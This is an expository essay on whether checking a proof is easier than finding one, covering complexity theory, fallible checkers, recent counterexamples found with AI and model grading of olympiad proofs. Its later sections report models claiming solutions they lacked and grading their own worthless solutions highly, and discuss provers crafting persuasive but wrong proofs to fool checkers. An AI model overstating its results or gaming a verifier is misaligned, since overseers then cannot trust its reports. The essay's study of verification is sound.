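# Is checking a proof easier than finding one for language models?

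## Finding and checking proofs in complexity theory

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from agreed assumptions. Finding a proof usually looks harder than checking one. A conjecture can stay open for a century, and then a specialist can check the finished proof in a few weeks. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that measures how much computation a problem requires, makes this impression precise. A computer can quickly check a proof written in a fully formal language, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a short one whenever it exists. The broader claim that judging a solution takes less ability or computation than producing it is called generator–verifier asymmetry.

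Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, now write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and developers often use another language model to judge them. The classical theory is about formal proofs. It is harder to say whether checking is easier than finding for prose proofs, partly because "checking" covers four tasks: confirming an error that somebody has pointed out, finding an error unaided, certifying that a whole proof has no invalidating error, and running a formal proof through a program. Here, a prover is the model or person that writes a proof, and a checker is the model, person or program that judges it. A checker can accept an invalid proof (a false acceptance) or reject a valid one (a false rejection).

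### Formal proofs, P and NP

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates the standard definition of a formal proof, which goes back about a hundred years to David Hilbert. A proof is a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₘ, where each Aᵢ either belongs to a fixed set of axioms or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. The last statement is the theorem. For instance, with the axioms P, P ⇒ Q and Q ⇒ R, the sequence P, P ⇒ Q, Q, Q ⇒ R, R is a five-line proof of R.

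Checking such a sequence needs no mathematical insight. A proof n symbols long has at most n lines. A program compares each line with the axioms and, if it matches none, tries every pair of earlier lines to see whether one yields it. There are fewer than n³ ways to combine a line with a pair, and each comparison takes about n steps at most, so the whole check takes at most on the order of n⁴ steps. Practical checkers are much faster, but even n⁴ is a polynomial (n raised to a fixed power), and complexity theorists use polynomial time as their working definition of "fast".

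P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate, a piece of extra information that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In symbols, a set of inputs L is in NP if there are a polynomial-time program M and a polynomial p such that

x ∈ L ⇔ there is a string w of length p(|x|) for which M(x, w) accepts,

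where |x| is the length of the input. Lance Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026): find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a program has 44,850 pairs to look up. Without the list, nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups. The definition is also one-sided. A list of names settles that such a group exists, but there is no obvious short document that would settle that none does.

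Every problem in P is in NP, since a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. No one knows whether the two classes are equal. Stephen Cook stated the question formally in *The P versus NP Problem*, which he wrote in 2000 for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize.

### Gödel's letter and the length of a proof

The question began as one about proofs. On 20 March 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann, who was ill with cancer and died the next year. The letter, available in English as *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann* (1956), describes a machine that takes a formula F of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists") and a number n, and determines whether F has a proof of length n, where length means the number of symbols. Building the machine is easy, because it can try every string of n symbols. Gödel wanted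 to know how long the best possible machine would take. He wrote Ψ(F, n) for the number of steps and defined

φ(n) = max over F of Ψ(F, n),

the time for the least convenient formula. He stated that φ(n) must grow at least as fast as kn for some constant k, and asked how much faster.

Gödel thought that if φ(n) grew only like kn or kn², machines could take over all of mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions except the choice of axioms. A mathematician could choose n so large that, if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, a blind search through strings of length 100 would have about 10¹⁷⁰ candidates to try. Gödel's machine would reduce the number of steps from N to roughly the logarithm of N, or the square of that logarithm. He considered this entirely possible and pointed to other finite problems where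 such reductions occur.

The logician Samuel Buss later proved the claim about kn in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* (1995). This lower bound is very weak, since it rules out only machines that take less than linear time. Buss also proved that Gödel's problem is NP-complete, meaning that it lies in NP and that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every other problem in NP. Membership in NP is easy to show, since the proof itself is the certificate. Map colouring illustrates why a fast algorithm would carry over to other problems. If a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match, a short formal proof can list the colouring and check each border. If it can't, sound axioms allow no proof that it can. A fast test for short proofs would therefore also be a fast test for colourings, and the same argument works for any other problem whose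 solutions have short certificates. Buss's result holds even in propositional logic, which lacks "for all" and "there exists".

The bound n has to be written in unary notation, as a row of n marks. In binary, the number one million takes up only 20 digits, so a short input could allow a proof a million symbols long, and merely reading the certificate would then take time exponential in the length of the input. Aaronson (2017) gives this reason for the convention in *P ?= NP*, a long survey of the field. The bound also has to count symbols rather than lines, because a single line of a proof can be any length, and a limit on lines leaves infinitely many candidates. Buss (1991) showed in *The undecidability of k-provability* that for the sequent calculus, a standard system of formal logic, no algorithm can decide whether a formula has a proof of at most k lines.

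Dropping the bound altogether has the same effect. A program can still list all proofs in order of length and stop when it reaches one that ends in F. If F has no proof, the program runs forever, and no amount of waiting can show that a proof won't turn up later. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. So no computable function of a theorem's length can give an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof, because a program could then search up to that limit and stop. Checking a written proof still takes time polynomial in the proof's length.

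Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, argued from experience against Gödel's optimism. In Buss's view, discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for people and machines, even working together, and some of that difficulty takes the form of questions about proofs of moderate length, so no feasible procedure reliably answers such questions. The premise about difficulty looks less secure than it did in 2021. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that the company's model Claude had helped to find. Still, one proof doesn't show that a fast general method exists, because such a method would have to handle every instance.

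### What the conjecture leaves open

Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but as of early December 2026 nobody has published a proof either way. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas require. The two companies had also recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, which says that solving the standard logical puzzle 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. So searching takes less time in the worst case than many theorists had assumed, but it may still take far longer than checking. Aaronson feels that a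 proof of P ≠ NP is not far off, while Fortnow does not expect a person or a machine to find one in his lifetime.

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would settle little about language models. Like Gödel's φ(n), which is a maximum over all formulas, the conjecture is about the worst case. It says that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs. An algorithm could still succeed on nearly all the inputs anyone cares about, and Computational Complexity makes this point about neural networks. The conjecture also concerns growth as n increases without limit. Aaronson notes that an algorithm that takes 1.0000001ⁿ steps counts as slow and one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as fast, though the first is preferable for any input of realistic size. P ≠ NP would also plausibly restrict human brains as well as computers. A prover that beats every living mathematician would need better rules of thumb than theirs,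 and no theorem rules those out.

The theory gives even less assurance about checking. A polynomial-time checking algorithm exists, but a language model asked whether a proof is correct may not carry it out. The model may skip a line, or accept a conclusion because it looks familiar. Training may also have made it better at writing proofs than at judging them, so its ability at each task has to be measured.

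Nesterov remarks that, to his knowledge, no mathematician has ever tried to submit an article with proofs that strictly follow Hilbert's system. An informal proof leaves routine steps to the reader. Gottlob Frege complained in 1893, in a passage Buss quotes, that one can make a proof look short "by skipping over many links in the chain of inference". A checker of an informal proof has to restore the missing links, and each one is a small version of Gödel's problem of deciding whether a short derivation leads from the earlier lines to the next.

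Checking an informal proof therefore includes finding the steps it leaves out. This search is usually much smaller than the prover's, because the text splits one long search into many short ones. If blind search needs N tries to fill a gap of 50 symbols, it needs 10N tries to fill ten such gaps, but N^10 to fill a single gap of 500 symbols. The advantage depends on where the gaps are. If the author writes "clearly" in place of the hard part of the proof, the checker faces nearly the whole original problem. A checker that fails to fill a gap also cannot easily tell whether the step is false or just too hard for it to prove, and one that fills the gap with a bad argument of its own will accept a bad proof.

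### Is verification easier in general?

John Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) disputes the inference from P versus NP that checking is easier than producing in general. NP contains, by definition, problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Wentworth argued that one may therefore infer only that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy. His counterexample uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

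Several readers objected that this changes the meaning of "verify". In the definition of NP, the checker receives a certificate along with the claim, but in Wentworth's example the author of the program supplies none. If the author must also supply a proof that the program halts, and the checker can reject any proof that is too hard to follow, checking becomes easy again. One reader contrasted deciding whether a program computes a given function, which is unsolvable in general, with checking a proof that it does, which is routine.

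Another, more technical reply was that checking can never be harder than finding for a fixed yes-or-no problem if we are free to choose what counts as a certificate. The certificate can be empty, and the checker can run the finder's algorithm. This is correct, but it is little help to anyone who hoped to use a weak checker on a strong prover, because a checker that solves the problem from scratch needs all of the prover's ability.

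For formal proofs, the objection from certificates seems decisive, because the checker receives the complete argument and a simple program can determine whether it is valid. Informal proofs fall between a bare program and a program with its proof of halting, since the prover supplies only part of the certificate. How much of Wentworth's point still holds for them depends on how much the prover leaves out.

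Whether checking is easier than finding also depends on the prover's aims. In the same discussion, a defender of the post argued that adversaries make checking hard, because a checker has to handle any input, and a prover under pressure to get its work accepted will tend to produce inputs that the checker handles badly. Sending back unclear proofs does not help against a wrong proof that looks clear. The opposing view was that someone could then point out the trick, and that people recognise such tricks fairly easily once they have seen them. But that argument is about confirming an error, and someone still has to find the error first.

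### Refuting a proof and certifying one

The discussion kept returning to the difference between confirming a reported flaw and ruling out all flaws. One participant observed that peer review is easier than writing papers only because reviewers do not have to catch everything. If missing a problem carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Another replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that standard either. The difference is clearer in computer security, where it is very hard to determine whether a piece of code has a vulnerability but quite easy to confirm a correct report of one. Yet a reader pointed out that a cycle in which an AI reports a flaw, people repair it and the AI reports the next one never gives people what they wanted, good reason to believe that no flaw remains.

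A proof is valid exactly when every step is valid, so a checker can refute it by finding one bad step but has to be right about every step to certify it. Refuting a proof leaves the theorem open, since another proof may work. The difference between refuting and certifying hardly matters for a program that checks formal proofs, because it checks every step without mistakes, but a fallible checker's small error rates add up over the steps.

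Suppose a checker judges each step of a 60-step proof independently. It catches a flawed step 90% of the time, wrongly flags a sound step 1% of the time, and accepts the proof only if it flags nothing. A sound proof passes with probability 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, so the checker rejects nearly half of correct 60-step proofs. A proof with a single flaw passes only if the checker misses the flaw and flags none of the other 59 steps, which happens with probability 0.10 × 0.99⁵⁹, or about 5.5%.

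| Steps in the proof | How the checker reads it | A sound proof passes | A proof with one flaw passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | once | 82% | 8.3% |
| 60 | once | 55% | 5.5% |
| 200 | once | 13% | 1.4% |
| 60 | three times, majority vote on each step | 98% | 2.8% |

The checker accepts a smaller share of flawed proofs as they get longer, but only because it accepts a smaller share of all proofs. At any length, it is 9.9 times as likely to accept a sound proof as one with a single flaw, and this ratio determines how much an acceptance raises the odds that a proof is sound. If half of the incoming proofs are sound and the rest have one flaw each, about 91% of the accepted ones are sound. If only one in ten is sound, which is closer to what happens when a prover attempts problems at the edge of its ability, the figure drops to about 52%. To accept 95% of sound 60-step proofs in a single reading,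 the checker would have to flag fewer than one sound step in a thousand.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, derive the same tension in a general setting, where a person with limited time questions a language model about its claim. Each additional check makes them more likely to catch a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one. The paper also shows that if a claim must meet J requirements and violates only one, a reviewer who tests one requirement at random finds the violation with probability only 1/J. For the 60-step proof with one flaw, a checker that picks a step at random ten times finds the flaw about 15% of the time.

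Repeating the check can reduce errors if the readings err independently. A checker that reads every step three times and goes by the majority would then pass 98% of sound proofs and 2.8% of flawed ones. But three readings by the same model may well share the same mistake. Steps in a real proof are not independent either, since a misunderstood definition can affect twenty of them at once.

If someone names the faulty step, the checker has to judge only one step instead of 60, so its error rates are the modest rates for a single step. With the same skill at each step, a model could therefore be reliable at judging reported errors but poor at certifying whole proofs.

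### Generate-and-verify and the graph-colouring tests

Cobbe and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, turned the hope that language models would check better than they write into a practical method. They had one model write many candidate solutions to a school-level problem, trained another to estimate which were correct, and returned the one with the highest score. If a prover succeeds one time in ten, 50 independent attempts produce at least one correct solution with probability above 99%, and a perfect checker would pick it out. With the step-by-step checker from the 60-step example, about half of the accepted proofs would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues caution that developers judge such verifiers by average performance, which can hide systematic failures that a prover could exploit.

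An early test of the hope used graph colouring, a problem whose solutions are very easy to check. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and a colouring is valid if no line joins two points of the same colour. Deciding whether a graph has a valid colouring with k colours is NP-complete. A short program can check a proposed colouring by looking at each line once and comparing the colours at its two ends.

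Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It was bad at colouring graphs and no better at judging colourings, so having it criticise and revise its own answers did not help. Having a sound external program check the answers did raise the success rate, but the content of the program's criticism mattered little. Most of the gain came from the extra attempts, which sometimes included a correct colouring that the program could recognise. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, also found that performance collapsed when GPT-4 checked itself and improved when a sound program did the checking. They tested it on graph colouring, an arithmetic puzzle and planning problems.

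GPT-4 is several generations old, so its scores aren't evidence of what models can check in late 2026. But the experiments showed early on that a language model can fail at a task that is trivial for an algorithm, even if the model could have written that algorithm on request.

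## Counterexamples to conjectures and published theorems

The conjecture that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n holds from 0 to 39 but fails at n = 40, where the formula gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. A search starting from 0 has to test 41 numbers for primality to find this counterexample, but a reader can check it with one line of arithmetic. The check is the same whether the 40 came from a search, a lucky guess or a faulty argument.

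A counterexample proves that a general claim is false. If a routine calculation can confirm the counterexample, a weak checker can judge the work of a much stronger prover, because the checker has few missing steps to fill in.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map in three dimensions takes a point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Some of these maps have a polynomial inverse, another polynomial map that takes every new point back to the original. In two dimensions, for example, (x, y) ↦ (x − y², y) is the inverse of (x, y) ↦ (x + y², y). One test for an inverse uses the nine partial derivatives of a three-dimensional map, which are the rates at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. They form a 3 × 3 table whose determinant, the Jacobian determinant, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volumes near a point.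 Wherever the determinant is not zero, the map takes nearby points to different places.

If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere (1 in the two-dimensional example). In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether the converse holds. The Jacobian conjecture is that every polynomial map of complex variables whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. Before 2026, mathematicians had proved this for all maps of degree at most 2 and, in two dimensions, for all maps of degree at most 100 (Gao 2026, *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*).

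On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and Harvard University, used the company's model Claude Fable 5. The map fits into a single post on X, which, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, made it easy for others to check. With u = 1 + xy, it is

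F₁ = u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

A reader has to confirm that the map sends at least two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse, and that the determinant is a nonzero constant. The first check takes arithmetic with a few fractions.

| (x, y, z) | F₁ | F₂ | F₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
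| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

The determinant takes longer. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) calls it a "tedious but simple calculus exercise", and computer algebra software can do it at once. A change of variables that Gao uses makes it short enough to do by hand. Put γ = 2 − 3xy − x²z. Wherever x is not zero, the map becomes

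F₁ = (u + u² − γu³)/x², F₂ = (2 + 4u − 3γu²)/x, F₃ = γx.

One can now go from (x, y, z) to (F₁, F₂, F₃) in two stages, by way of (x, u, γ), and multiply the determinants of the stages. For the first stage, u changes with y at rate x, and γ changes with z at rate −x², so the determinant is x · (−x²) = −x³. For the second, expanding along the row for F₃ gives

[γ(−3u² − 2u³ + 3γu⁴) + (2 + 3γu² + 2γu³ − 3γ²u⁴)]/x³ = 2/x³,

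because everything in the bracket except the 2 cancels. The product is −2. Since the determinant is a polynomial, it can't jump to another value at x = 0, so it is −2 everywhere.

By 21 July, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had confirmed both facts in Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Once they had written out the nine partial derivatives, verifying the determinant took three commands. They also proved that adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged produces a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case was still open when Gao revised the paper on 4 November.

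Finding the map looks far harder. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, compares the number of conditions with the number of coefficients available to meet them. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree as high as 18, and a polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one. All of them have to vanish, but a polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, and the map consists of three such polynomials at most. Tao concluded that a brute-force search was very unlikely to succeed. (The post puts the number of conditions at 1,299, a slip that anyone can confirm by working out 21 × 20 × 19/6 − 1.)

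A more selective search needs far fewer unknowns. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how someone could have found the map without AI. His former student Stefan Maubach pointed out that F₃ = x(2 − 3xy − x²z) is a product of two non-constant polynomials. No coordinate of a map with a polynomial inverse can factor like this, because substituting the inverse would write a single variable as such a product. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), van den Essen therefore starts with the simplest suitable third coordinate, x + x²y + x³z, and looks for two others of the form a + bz and c + dz, where a, b, c and d are polynomials in x and y.

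The determinant is then a quadratic in z. Its z² coefficient vanishes if b = u³ and d = xu² for some polynomial u. The z coefficient leads to u = 1 + λxy, a = y²p(u) and c = yq(u), where λ is a number and p and q are quadratics. That leaves six unknown numbers. Requiring the remaining part to be constant gives 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, so λ = −2/3, and this also determines the other five. The result is Alpöge's map with its coordinates rescaled.

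The derivation takes a few pages of elementary algebra, but van den Essen had seen the answer, and he took the option that seemed simplest whenever he had a choice. A mathematician without the answer would have had little reason to expect these choices to lead to a counterexample, and most experts had no particular reason to look for one of this form. Van den Essen also remarks that it wasn't clear how Alpöge had found the map, beyond the use of AI. This doesn't matter for checking the map, because its determinant is −2 even if the model reasoned badly.

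### The unit distance conjecture

Refutations don't always come with such an object. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid has at least n^(1 + c/log log n) such pairs for some constant c > 0. He conjectured that, for some constant C and all sufficiently large n, no set of n points has more than n^(1 + C/log log n) such pairs. The exponent in this bound slowly approaches 1 as n grows. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, there are n points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs.

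A single arrangement of points could not disprove the conjecture, because a defender could choose a larger C or N so that the arrangement no longer violates the bound. The disproof therefore needs an infinite family of arrangements, and a reader has to follow a proof that the family exists and has enough unit distances. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, simplify the argument and work out a case with explicit numbers. The exponent in that case exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. By their formulas, writing down the number of points in one set would take more than 10¹⁸ digits, so the set itself would not fit on a disk. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, has since raised the exponent to 1.014.

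OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* sets out the argument. Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. Some circles pass through many of them because certain whole numbers factor in many ways in this system. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of richer number systems, in which each number has f complex coordinates instead of one, and f grows without limit along the sequence. It looked for numbers whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. Adding such a number to a point moves the point by one unit in each coordinate, so the move still has length 1 when we keep only the first coordinate and plot it in the plane.

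The next step is to show that there are many such moves. Fix t ordinary prime numbers that split completely into factors in every system of the sequence. They give tf pairs of factors, and choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^(tf) different products. These products fall into at most H^f classes for some constant H, so one class contains at least (2^t/H)^f of them. Comparing each product in this class with one fixed member of the class gives a different move of length 1. So there are at least e^(γf) moves, where γ = t log 2 − log H, and the construction makes γ positive.

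The points are those of a lattice that lie inside a bounded window. Some moves lead out of the window, but if the lattice is positioned well, at least ½n·e^(γf/2) unit distances remain among the n points. By a packing argument, n is at most e^(Bf) for a constant B. Hence f ≥ (log n)/B, and the number of unit distances is at least ½n^(1 + γ/(2B)).

This requires suitable number systems with arbitrarily large f but the same t primes and the same H. The model obtained them from Golod and Shafarevich's theorem that, in a certain class of finite groups, a group with d generators must have more than d²/4 relations. The construction produces a group with too few relations to be finite, so the sequence of number systems never ends. To check this part, a reader has to know the theorem, confirm that its conditions hold and count the relations correctly, and a program that evaluates polynomials can't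 help with that.

Still, the checking went quickly. According to OpenAI, an AI grading pipeline first assigned high confidence to the model's answer. Employees then examined it, and the company sent a draft to outside mathematicians after AI-assisted checking and rewriting. One of them, Daniel Litt, already knew the Golod–Shafarevich construction and writes in the *Remarks* that it did not take long to become convinced. Victor Wang thinks verification went smoothly partly because a full argument fits into a few pages, and suspects that people might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer one.

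The mathematicians disagreed about how much harder the disproof had been to find than to check. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that experts like those who read the proof would have found a counterexample if they had assembled a month earlier to look for one and had spent as much time on it as they spent reading and thinking about the proof. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number systems and failed, warns against declaring a finished proof obvious. He had considered letting the degree grow but found the idea "very scary". Will Sawin explains that the approach looked unpromising partly because the most natural generalisation, which fixes a number system and lets the set of points grow, recovers Erdős's bound exactly, whichever system one picks.

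Timothy Gowers, another contributor to the *Remarks*, gives a rough measure that helps reconcile these accounts. Suppose k bits of hints are enough for an expert to reconstruct a proof in time t. Without the hints, the expert can try all 2^k possibilities, so the difficulty of finding the proof is something like 2^k + t. Gowers's first hint for the unit distance problem is "Look for a counterexample", which was worth more than the one bit it appears to be because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Wood's imagined team would have started with that hint, and van den Essen had a similar one in the factorisation of F₃. Each further bit doubles the search but barely affects the time needed to check the finished proof, so lacking even a short list of hints can account for decades of failure.

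The difference between the two refutations is clearest in formal verification. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formalisation of the unit distance disproof in Lean, another program that checks formal proofs. The formalisation has 14,831 lines and assumes two earlier results without proof. People compared the statements of these results by hand with the published versions. An independent formalisation has about 33,000 lines and assumes the same two results.

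Wood also expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. A persuasive but wrong argument could have fooled readers of the unit distance disproof, but it could not have fooled them about the value of the Jacobian determinant, which can be calculated directly.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the vast majority of open problems call for a proof of a general statement, rather than an object that a program can check. Even among problems that AI has solved, counterexamples are a minority. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 78 among the 372 problems in OpenAI's release of October 2026, or 21%. Some of those 78 may also need long proofs.

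### Errors in published theorems

Published theorems are also general claims, and some of them are false. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a systematic search for such cases in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). Gehrunger and colleagues at MathArena, a project that evaluates language models on mathematics, asked OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems of papers on the preprint server arXiv and to look for explicit counterexamples. A second stage verified each counterexample and classified it by severity. An "edge" case is a gap in the literal wording of a theorem whose intended meaning is clear. A minor error has a simple repair, and a major one means that the authors have to rework a central claim. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

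| Worst finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 234 (35.67%) | 83 (60.58%) |
| Edge | 183 (27.9%) | 30 (21.9%) |
| Minor | 200 (30.49%) | 22 (16.06%) |
| Major | 39 (5.95%) | 2 (1.46%) |

In the earlier period, the model reported counterexamples to results in nearly two-thirds of the papers, but most were harmless edge cases. For example, a theorem about all finite sets might fail for the empty set, and adding the word "nonempty" would probably fix it.

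Two of the later papers had major errors, compared with about eight expected at the earlier rate. If the rate had not changed, a difference at least this favourable to the later papers would occur by chance about one time in sixty. The fall is therefore probably real, but the true later rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. The rise in papers with no counterexample, from 36% to 61%, is much too large to be due to chance.

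Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already run an AI check and fixed the errors it found, as colleagues had said in private. Gehrunger's other explanation is that AI wrote parts of more of the recent papers, and that a model may miss more of the mistakes in such work. Only the first explanation implies that the papers have improved.

The table slightly favours the first explanation. Major errors fell by about three quarters, minor ones by nearly half and edge cases by about a fifth, roughly as expected if authors saw a list of problems and fixed the serious ones first. It is also not obvious why AI-written proofs should protect false theorems from this kind of search, since a counterexample contradicts the statement however persuasive the proof is. But a model looking for counterexamples may use weak steps in the proof as leads, and a smoothly written proof gives it fewer.

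Acknowledged AI use gives another rough test. Over a quarter of arXiv papers in August and September acknowledged using AI. If the model had found no major errors in those papers and nothing had changed in the others, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 4.5%, or six papers. For it to fall to two papers, either AI use must have been considerably more common than the acknowledgements suggest, or chance must have contributed. This applies to both explanations, since authors who check their drafts with AI may not mention it. A direct test would be to plant known false theorems in papers of both kinds and measure how many the model catches.

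In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) reports using AI to check a few dozen published papers in familiar research areas. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five. Some of the AI's objections were counterexamples to stated theorems. In one of Castillo-Ramirez's own papers, from 2023, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol objected that the proof of Theorem 17 wrongly described the kernels of certain maps, though the theorem still seemed to hold. A co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier.

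Flags appeal to Castillo-Ramirez because they take little effort to check. If someone claims that Lemma 3.2 fails for n = 2 and shows why, a specialist can confirm it in a few minutes, while certifying every proof in the paper could take weeks. A checker would therefore be worth having even if most of its flags were wrong, since a specialist spending ten minutes on each could look into 20 in an afternoon.

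Not long ago most flags were wrong. In May 2025 Guijin Son and colleagues published SPOT, a benchmark of scientific papers from several fields with errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21.1% of the listed errors, and only 6.1% of its flags matched a listed error. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because SPOT covered more than mathematics and counted a flag on a real but unlisted error against the model. Five correct flags out of five are also weak evidence of a high success rate, since a checker whose flags were right only 55% of the time would get that result about one time in twenty. Even so, a checker whose flags were right 6.1% of the time would get it less than once in a million tries.

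### When a search finds nothing

Castillo-Ramirez does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the remaining papers, and MathArena's totals have the same limitation, since the 39 major errors in the earlier period are only the ones the model found. If all 39 are real, a search that finds four in five major errors has missed one in about ten more of the 656 papers. A search that finds half has missed one in 39 more, or roughly one in sixteen of the papers without a reported major error. Estimating how likely a paper with no reported error is to be correct requires knowing the share of errors the search misses, and confirming the reported errors does not measure that share.

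A search can miss a counterexample because it looks in the wrong places. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39 but not for n = 40, so a search that stops at 39 finds no counterexample to the claim that it is always prime. Mathematicians failed for 87 years to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, although one exists that is short enough to fit in a social media post. Failing to find a counterexample is stronger evidence for a claim when the search is thorough and counterexamples, if any exist, are likely to be common. Both conditions are hard to judge for a theorem at the edge of current research.

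Some false conjectures and theorems have no counterexample that a reader can check by calculation. The unit distance conjecture was false, but no finite set of points disproves it. Refuting a false theorem that some object exists requires proving that every candidate fails.

A true theorem can also have an invalid proof. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, so searching for counterexamples to 16/64 = 1/4 will not expose the invalid method. Theorem 17 in Castillo-Ramirez's paper seems to be a research-level example. MathArena would have had no reason to flag it, since it searched for counterexamples to the theorems themselves. A counterexample to a theorem shows that every proof of it contains an error, and a reader can often find the error by checking each step against the counterexample until one fails. If the theorem is true, no counterexample exists, so the reader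 has to examine the proof itself.

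## Marking competition proofs against expert graders

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and its American counterpart, the USAMO, contestants write full proofs, and expert markers give each one a whole number of points from 0 to 7. A proof judged correct gets a 7. Lower marks depend on how far the attempt got, so a proof with only minor errors gets a 6 and an attempt that makes some relevant progress gets a 1. A marker therefore has to find the errors and decide how serious they are. Researchers can ask a language model to mark the same proofs and compare its marks with the experts'.

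### The USAMO 2025 study

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had 11 models attempt each of the six 2025 USAMO problems four times, and two experts independently marked every solution. The best model averaged 12.6 out of 42 points, and seven of the 11 averaged 2.0 or less. The models' answers almost always included a claim to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants typically know whether they have solved one.

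Three of the models then marked all the solutions. Each worked from a marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of finished marking. The table gives average totals out of 42.

| Solutions by | Experts | o4-mini | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 23.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 | 17.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 | 21.0 |
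| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 19.0 | 18.4 |
| Average of all 11 models | 4.6 | 9.4 | 18.7 | 17.5 |

o3-mini gave its own solutions nearly 22 times as many points as the experts did. If a marker inflated every total by the same amount, one could simply subtract it, but o3-mini and Claude 3.7 also got the order wrong. Claude 3.7 gave more points to its own nearly worthless solutions than to the best ones in the study.

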